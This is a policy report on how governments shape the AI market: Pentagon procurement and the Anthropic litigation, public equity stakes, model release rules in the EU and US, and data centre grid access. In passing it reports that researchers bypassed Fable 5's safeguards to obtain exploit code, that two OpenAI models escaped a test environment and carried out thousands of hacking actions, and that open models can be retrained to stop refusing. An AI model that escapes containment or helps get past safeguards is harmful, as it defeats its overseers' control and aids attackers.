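The Defense Department also spread its early purchases among several companies. In the summer of 2025, its AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This kept four suppliers in competition for military work but did less to help new companies enter the market, since all four were already leading developers.

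Public figures don't reliably show how much the department spends on each developer's models, so it is hard to tell whether the four awards produced four real suppliers. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the department may spend much less. When an agency buys a model through a cloud company or reseller, the contract record usually lists that company instead of the developer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

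In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people in control. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

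The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses might cause trouble during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them for permission for any exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

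On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms or be labeled a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label about an hour later. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The same day, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

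### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, given the company no chance to respond first and exceeded its powers under the older of the two laws. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

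In the America First Policy Institute's statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A week after the ruling, Michael insisted that the department's label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

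On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported the majority's view that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

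The judges also disagreed about the danger. The appeals court's majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. For Claude Gov, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

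By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were enough to make Claude a potential risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every developer's AI is unpredictable, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on the government's distrust.

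The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals ruling leaves the label in force under the 2018 law but does not restore the broader measures that Lin struck down.

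### How far one buyer's power reaches

The largest contract at stake was small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's annual value. This is a litigant's estimate, but a large difference is plausible because the measures reached far beyond the department's own purchases.

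| Government action | Who has to stop using or dealing with Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The department, for that contract |
| Supply chain label | The department, and contractors in the defence work it covers |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency |
| Hegseth's announcement, read literally | Any company that does business with the military, in all its commercial dealings |

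Hegseth's version could have threatened Anthropic's survival. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Nvidia, which supplies chips Anthropic cannot do without, also sells to the military. Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's cloud capacity, also have military contracts. Concentration among chip and cloud suppliers therefore increases the government's power over developers, since pressure on a few companies could deprive a developer of compute. Anthropic argued that the law did not allow such a broad boycott, and that contractors could keep using Claude in work unrelated to their defence contracts. Lin agreed that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott.

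Some customers acted before the courts ruled. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns. One of its partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract from Claude to a competing model, although that agency has nothing to do with the military. Trade associations told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that members were having to rebuild products that contained Claude. A cautious contractor may drop a supplier even if it expects the government to lose in court, because it could lose its own government business in the meantime.

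A shared platform that lets hundreds of officials switch between AI suppliers also lets one official remove a supplier for all of them. On the day of Trump's order, the GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its shared platform, USAi.

If four suppliers had equal shares of the department's AI purchases and one left, the concentration index would rise from 2,500 to about 3,333. The remaining three might be able to charge more, but they would not gain more control over how the military uses their models, because Hegseth ordered officials in January to put "any lawful use" into every AI services contract. The department can keep several competing suppliers and still make all of them accept the same terms.

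The department's power had limits. Anthropic refused the terms and had the money to fight in two courts. The department also gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests it could not immediately do without the model. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. A developer with few comparable competitors can bargain with even the largest customer. A small company that depended on one federal contract would probably have had to accept the terms or close.

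### From customer to shareholder

The US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, using grant money that it had promised Intel but not yet handed over. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

Even a mostly passive shareholder can influence a company through the terms of its investment. The US government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it also received the right to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. Buying those shares below the market price would dilute the other shareholders, so the right discourages a sale that the government does not want.

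OpenAI may donate shares to a public wealth fund, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. On 2 July 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* relayed a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government a stake. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the figure at between 1 and 5 per cent and described more than a year of talks with the White House.

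The idea has support across party lines. The Wire China lists Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders among those interested in a fund that would share the wealth from AI with ordinary citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed similar ideas. The administration reportedly also held talks with other developers, hoping to obtain shares before the companies went public.

The reports described talks but no agreement on terms. Three weeks later, Kalash still described the OpenAI stake as something the parties had reportedly discussed. OpenAI has since continued to raise private money, including in the November share sale at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

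### Would a public stake spread the gains?

At that valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $184 for each of about 340 million Americans. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value every year, as a cautious endowment might, each person would receive about $7 a year. If OpenAI distributed no profits, the fund would have to sell shares to pay even that. The payments could become much larger if AI came to produce most of the economy's income, the case supporters have in mind, but they would disappear if OpenAI failed.

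A public stake in OpenAI would spread income but not the ability to build AI. OpenAI would keep the same chips, staff and customers, and the transfer would create no new competitor. Citizens would gain as shareholders when OpenAI charged high prices, but they would also pay those prices as customers.

The main objection is that one government would own part of a company that it also regulates and buys from. The same government reviews some new models before release. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the problem of regulatory conflicts. If a competition case reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, for example, the public fund would lose $12.5 billion on paper. Customers might gain more from lower prices, but the loss would appear in the fund's accounts immediately, while the gains would be hard to measure. The Wire China adds that a government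 with a stake may treat the company as too big to fail.

A government stake in one AI developer gives the Treasury a financial interest in that developer beating its competitors. The US already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in federal tax, a larger claim than a 5 per cent stake, and it still brings antitrust cases against profitable companies. But the tax applies to OpenAI and its competitors alike, so it gives the Treasury little reason to care which of them wins.

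Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce that favouritism. But they would also give the government an interest in protecting all of them from newcomers in which it owned no shares. A fund could avoid this by requiring shares from any developer above a certain size, including newcomers once they reached that size.

Companies have reasons to welcome a public shareholder. Kalash suggests that a small public stake could protect a developer from strict regulation or a forced break-up, which would cost it more than the stake. If it did, the public would receive a few per cent of the shares but lose some of its protection against the company's market power.

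### Separating the owner from the regulator

Kalash would attach strict limits to any public stake, including the separate fund already described for India and other safeguards against more specific risks.

| Risk | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Officials use shares to control a model's answers | Capped or suspended votes; no board seats, or independent directors with a purely financial task |
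| The government protects its own company | Full powers for competition authorities; no exemption from liability or safety rules |
| Agencies favour the company as customers | Open bidding and records that auditors can check |
| Taxpayers rescue the company | No promise of a bailout or of contracts to keep it alive |
| A failed company leaves agencies without a service | A duty to keep critical services running; essential materials held by a third party |

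Limits on the government's votes as a shareholder are easy to write and enforce, but they restrict one of its weaker forms of power. The government owned no shares in Anthropic when it tried to cut the company off from its customers. A president who can appoint the heads of agencies and cancel contracts has little need for shareholder votes. The Chinese state's influence over DeepSeek does not depend on owning shares either.

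The rules on purchasing and competition law therefore matter more than the rules on votes, and are harder to enforce. Open bidding can still favour one company if officials write the requirements to suit its product. A competition authority can keep all its legal powers and choose not to bring a case. Outsiders would struggle to prove either kind of favouritism, though published bids and written reasons for dropping cases would help.

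Kalash also proposes that the public take part of its return in kind. A developer that benefits from public contracts, chips or electricity could provide computing credits to start-ups and universities, adopt open technical standards or give researchers access to its models. These measures would do more for diffusion than a yearly payment of $7 because they would help other organisations build and test AI. But credits that work only on the developer's own cloud or models would risk locking users in, just as the cloud credits in the American research programme do.

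## Release rules: open models and government review in the US and EU

A government can influence the AI market by deciding what a developer must do before it releases a model. The EU does this through the AI Act, which imposes fewer duties on most open-weight models than on closed ones. The US mostly let developers decide how to release models until June 2026. It then set up early government access to the strongest models and made Anthropic withdraw two of them.

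### How a safety rule changes a market

Safety testing and paperwork are mostly fixed costs, so they burden small developers more. Suppose two developers each earn 50 cents per unit sold, and a new rule costs each of them $20 million a year. Each would need the earnings from 40 million units to cover that cost, which is a larger share of the smaller developer's sales.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
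|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $500 million | $25 million |
| Profit after the rule | $480 million | $5 million |
| Share of profit lost | 4% | 80% |

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but a firm that outgrows the exemption then loses profit. If the rule covered only developers that sell at least 60 million units, the smaller developer would keep its $25 million profit and could earn almost $30 million by growing to just under the threshold. Once it crossed the threshold, its profit would drop to $10 million, and it would have to sell 100 million units to get back to $30 million. Introducing the duties in stages would make the drop smaller.

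A frontier AI law can set its threshold by company or by model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. California's 2025 frontier AI law used both tests. Its heaviest duties applied to developers that had trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue was exempt from those duties, though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's.

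A developer that releases a model's weights may also be liable for what strangers do with them. Suppose 1,000 organisations modify a published model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of harm. If the original developer has to pay, its expected bill is $50 million, for copies that may earn it nothing and that it cannot switch off. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have partly extended responsibility in this way by requiring developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care over the risks from cheaply modified versions as well.

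A 30-day wait would also use up a quarter of a model's four-month lead, unless its competitors had to wait too. An established company can earn revenue from its older products in the meantime, but a start-up preparing its first launch has nothing else to sell.

### The EU's published threshold

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

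Developers of open models do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights do not show where the data came from.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. A common approximation shows roughly which models qualify:

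training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million GPU-hours and would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The roughly 18 million GPU-hours that India reportedly gave Sarvam would be more than enough. An open developer can therefore lose the exemption long before it can match the leading developers' spending.

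Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can keep a training run just under a threshold, and that better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without pushing its compute over the limit. DeepSeek's V3, a leading open model when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue against that classification.

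The EU also limits the duties of companies that make small changes to existing models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most businesses that adapt an open model to their own documents would use far less.

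Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining model developers in August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 million in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to 75 per cent of it, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

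In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose delaying the duties for general-purpose models or changing the 10²⁵ threshold. It also proposed extending some concessions for small companies to firms with up to 750 employees, so companies could grow larger before losing them.

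### American policy up to the June order

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed developer. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

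In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

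### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department required an export licence for any foreign person to use them, inside or outside the US (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

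The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the results were right, the order took a closed model off the market while anyone could still download an open one with the same ability.

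Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

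OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration was approving customers case by case. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described this as a short-term step at the government's request and objected to making it the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

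Anthropic's earlier fight with the Defense Department made the government's treatment of the company look suspicious. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The restriction on OpenAI is evidence that the government wasn't only punishing Anthropic, though OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after it had launched.

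Think tanks on the left and right have called the result a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created one from the start. A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product has good reason to comply with a request even when it is voluntary.

### A framework only some companies have seen

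On 4 August officials showed invited companies the framework that the June order required. They do not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It does not apply to open models, and probably not to many companies with less advanced systems.

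| | EU AI Act | US framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Classified test of hacking skills |
| Open models | Partly exempt unless they pose systemic risk | Exempt for now |
| Before release | Testing and notification, but no approval | Up to 30 days' government access, officially voluntary |
| Means of enforcement | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | None in the June order, but export controls in practice |
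| Who can read the rules | Anyone | Companies that officials have briefed |

Keeping the review framework secret gives the briefed companies an advantage. Semafor reported industry concern that other firms may not opt in because they know too little about the review. An unbriefed developer can't easily plan a launch date or reassure customers that the government won't withdraw its model. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the framework's coverage among the things outsiders did not know.

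The open-model exemption may not last. At the August meeting, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). That month the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models outright nor put their developers on its export blacklist for distilling American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

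### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The estimate covered products such as recruitment software. The proposal did not yet contain duties for general-purpose models, and there is no comparable public figure for what those duties have cost developers since August 2025.

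OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 gives some idea of what safety testing of frontier models costs. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in older A100 chips, on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, and staff probably cost more. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, and later promised the government dedicated teams and significant computing power for its tests.

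Both companies would have done some of this work without a rule, so the figures overstate what regulation adds. But they also leave out lost sales, which may be the larger cost. Neither company has said how much revenue it lost during the restrictions, and nobody outside the government and the briefed companies can estimate the cost of a review whose terms are secret. The claim that these rules burden small developers more is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

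### Who gets the strongest models first

Selective access began as Anthropic's own policy. The company gave Mythos to a limited group in April through Project Glasswing, and by early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. It limited access for security reasons, to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them just as easily. When Microsoft repairs Windows, its customers benefit without using Mythos themselves.

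The chosen companies still gain an advantage over their competitors. A large cloud provider can check its own products with the best tool available, then advertise their security when bidding against a smaller firm that is still waiting. The law firm briefing *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from Fenwick, describes the undefined criteria for trusted partners as a significant competitive consideration. The June restoration also favoured American organisations over the programme's foreign members, who had to wait.

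Selective access therefore concentrates the use of AI even when its purpose is good, and how much depends on who gets access and for how long. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which would spread access beyond the large technology companies. If the best Chinese models are three to six months behind, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated, defenders have a head start of about that long before attackers can use something similar. Restrictions that last much longer would mostly hold back law-abiding customers.

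### The case against publishing dangerous models

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious accounts and improve its filters when somebody gets past them, as Anthropic did in June. Developers can't do either for an open model that people run on their own computers. Users can also train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a small fraction of what the model cost to build. If researchers later discover that a model helps people make weapons, its developer can withdraw it if it is closed, but can't recall the copies people have downloaded if it is open.

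Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by the danger it adds to the tools people already have. Open models also let small companies find flaws in their own software without asking anyone for access. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it stays contained. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cites.

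The comparison with existing tools was more reassuring in 2024, when the Commerce Department made its recommendation. As open models approach the frontier, a new release is more likely to give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. This is a good reason to test the most capable open models before publication, since they cannot be fixed afterwards, but it does not justify burdening developers of the many small models far from the frontier.

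Companies with an interest in open models oppose early limits on them. Nvidia, Palantir and Meta were among those who signed a July letter warning that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The warning about China is still reasonable, because an American rule cannot stop China's Moonshot from publishing its models.

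American law also makes restrictions difficult. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Even so, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That would mean clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. These protections would also help small developers without political connections.

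### Does the American system favour the leaders or restrain them?

The system may reward closeness to the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly hold back one developer's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though the exemption for open models was meant to spare open-model developers trouble.

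On the other reading, the system mainly restrains the largest developers. Only their models are advanced enough to face review, and a developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model during the 30 days. This limit could matter more than the delay to sales, because a developer that uses each model to help build the next would lose up to a month of that work while competitors further behind continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks the administration fears a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

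The second reading better fits developers' experience so far. Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable sales and OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 for about 12 days, while the government delayed no open models. Those delays were probably too short to change anyone's market position. The first reading better fits the companies that use the models, since officials had a say in which of them got Mythos and GPT-5.6 early. It may later fit developers too, because a newcomer that reaches the frontier would face a review process that its established competitors already know and helped to shape.

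If the framework were extended to open models, American open-weight developers would have to wait up to 30 days before publishing, while Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba could decline to take part. Unless the US government also restricted the use of Chinese models, the review would hold back the American companies that compete most directly with them.

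## Electricity and permits: who can connect a large data centre

Getting electricity for a large data centre can take much longer than a 30-day government review of a new model. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies power to northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, warned that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Governments influence how long data centres wait and which ones connect first, because they issue permits, regulate the grid and decide who pays for new lines and power plants.

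### From an empty site to a running data centre

The order of the steps varies, and companies usually work on several at once.

| Step | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The company buys or reserves a site near high-voltage lines | Cash to hold several sites at once |
| Permits | Local and state officials, and sometimes federal ones, approve the project | An existing site with the right permissions |
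| Grid study | Engineers check whether lines and power plants can carry the extra demand | Spare capacity on an existing connection |
| Queue | The project waits for its turn | An early application |
| Upgrades | The utility builds lines and substations | Ability to pay for the work in advance |
| Deposit | The company guarantees payment, often before the upgrades start | A strong credit rating |
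| Connection | Power arrives, sometimes with a right to interrupt it | Other data centres that can take over the work |

A company with dozens of data centres also has an advantage when the grid operator asks it to cut demand for a few hours, because it can move some work to other sites. The owner of a single site has to pause its customers' work or run its own generators.

Developers often apply for grid connections in several places for a data centre they will build only once, so utilities ask for deposits or minimum payments. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator let the utility AEP Ohio charge large new data centres for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Some of the withdrawn projects were probably speculative, while others may have been serious but short of money. Only the loss of serious projects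 would make AI more concentrated, and the totals do not show how many of those were withdrawn.

An existing grid connection can also help an outsider. Bitcoin miners secured large connections before the AI boom, and several now rent out their sites for AI. But their customers include hyperscalers such as Microsoft, which agreed in November 2025 to pay one miner, IREN, $9.7 billion over five years for computing capacity.

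### Federal permits and federal land

President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025 to speed up permits. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 MW of demand. Officials can also admit projects for national security or other reasons.

The spending test is much easier to meet. On the figures given earlier, the planned EU gigafactories would cost roughly $23 million to $46 million per megawatt. If the Commerce Secretary counts the chips as part of the investment, a data centre of only 11 to 22 MW would reach $500 million at those prices. A mid-sized cloud company could therefore qualify, but most university computing centres could not.

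The order directs agencies to exempt more types of project from full environmental review and to simplify air and water permits. Construction Dive, a trade publication, concluded that the order makes permitting much easier for projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But many data centres on private land need little federal approval, and the order cannot override a town council's decision or provide new power lines.

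The government can also offer land. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department asked companies in April 2025 for ideas on building AI data centres on its property. In July the department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A site with good transmission lines can save years, but the developer still has to finance the buildings, chips and power.

### National rules for large users

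States regulate how utilities serve their customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to standardise how large users connect to the grid nationwide. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones, but did not impose what Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) calls a "single national tariff".

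FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) concerns PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws at least 50 MW at one site from high-voltage lines. It asked PJM for clear application and study procedures, more information about upgrade costs, and services for customers willing to use less power when the grid is strained.

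FERC also told PJM to minimise disruption to existing commercial arrangements and to allow time to finish nearly complete agreements. This is fair to companies that have already invested, but it means latecomers are the first to face any stricter rules.

A data centre beside a power plant can take electricity directly from the plant, but its operator usually still wants the grid as a backup. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer such sites three kinds of grid service.

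| Service | What the data centre gets |
|---|---|
| Full network service | Normal supply after all upgrades are complete, with interruptible supply until then |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of grid power, reserved for at least a year |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power that PJM can interrupt |

A 300 MW data centre with 250 MW of its own supply might reserve only 50 MW from the grid. Before these changes, it would probably have had to wait for every upgrade needed to serve the full 300 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In July 2026 FERC approved part of PJM's plan for these services and asked for further changes (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, 2026).

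### The shortage in PJM

PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, it bought 138,318 MW and was 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliable supply, according to PJM (2026). It had also fallen short in the previous auction. PJM expects demand at the busiest hour to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and expects data centres to account for 30,000 MW of that.

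Every plant that wins in a PJM capacity auction normally gets the same price, so one new customer can raise everybody's bills. If a 1,000 MW data centre raised the price by $10 per megawatt per day, charges on 138,318 MW would rise by about $505 million a year, although the data centre's own capacity bill would be only about $122 million. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions, according to market monitor figures reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

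In July the price in the PJM capacity auction hit a cap of $325 per megawatt per day. Without the cap it would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The cap saved customers about $11.6 billion a year for the same amount of capacity, but it made new power plants less profitable. While the price is at the cap, another data centre makes the capacity shortage worse instead of raising the price.

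PJM's independent market monitor wanted large users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission for them. PJM's board preferred to let them connect if they brought their own capacity or accepted power cuts on request (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*). On 9 October FERC rejected most of the resulting plan, finding that PJM's rules for cutting off large users that lacked matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

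PJM tried again on 16 November, proposing to study power plants and large users together, in one year instead of two, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Applicants would have to show earlier that they were ready to build and could pay. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC agrees, a faster study would not shorten the time it takes to build a substation.

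The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large technology companies, opposes the plan. Miller (2026) argues on its behalf in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow both new power plants and new customers. A joint study does carry that risk, since the results for many projects can change if one large project drops out. The opposition also suggests that the largest companies do not see the stricter entry requirements as an advantage for them.

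The size of the shortage is uncertain. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 MW, but it might need as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. PJM has no queue of its own for large users and relies on utilities to report them. It now requires utilities to ask these customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026).

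### What bringing your own power costs

FERC rejected PJM's rules on large customers bringing their own capacity, but other grid operators included such rules in their November proposals (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Requiring a new data centre to bring its own capacity protects households because the data centre adds supply along with demand. The requirement does not settle who pays for new transmission lines, a gap that consumer advocates from five states also found in FERC's June order.

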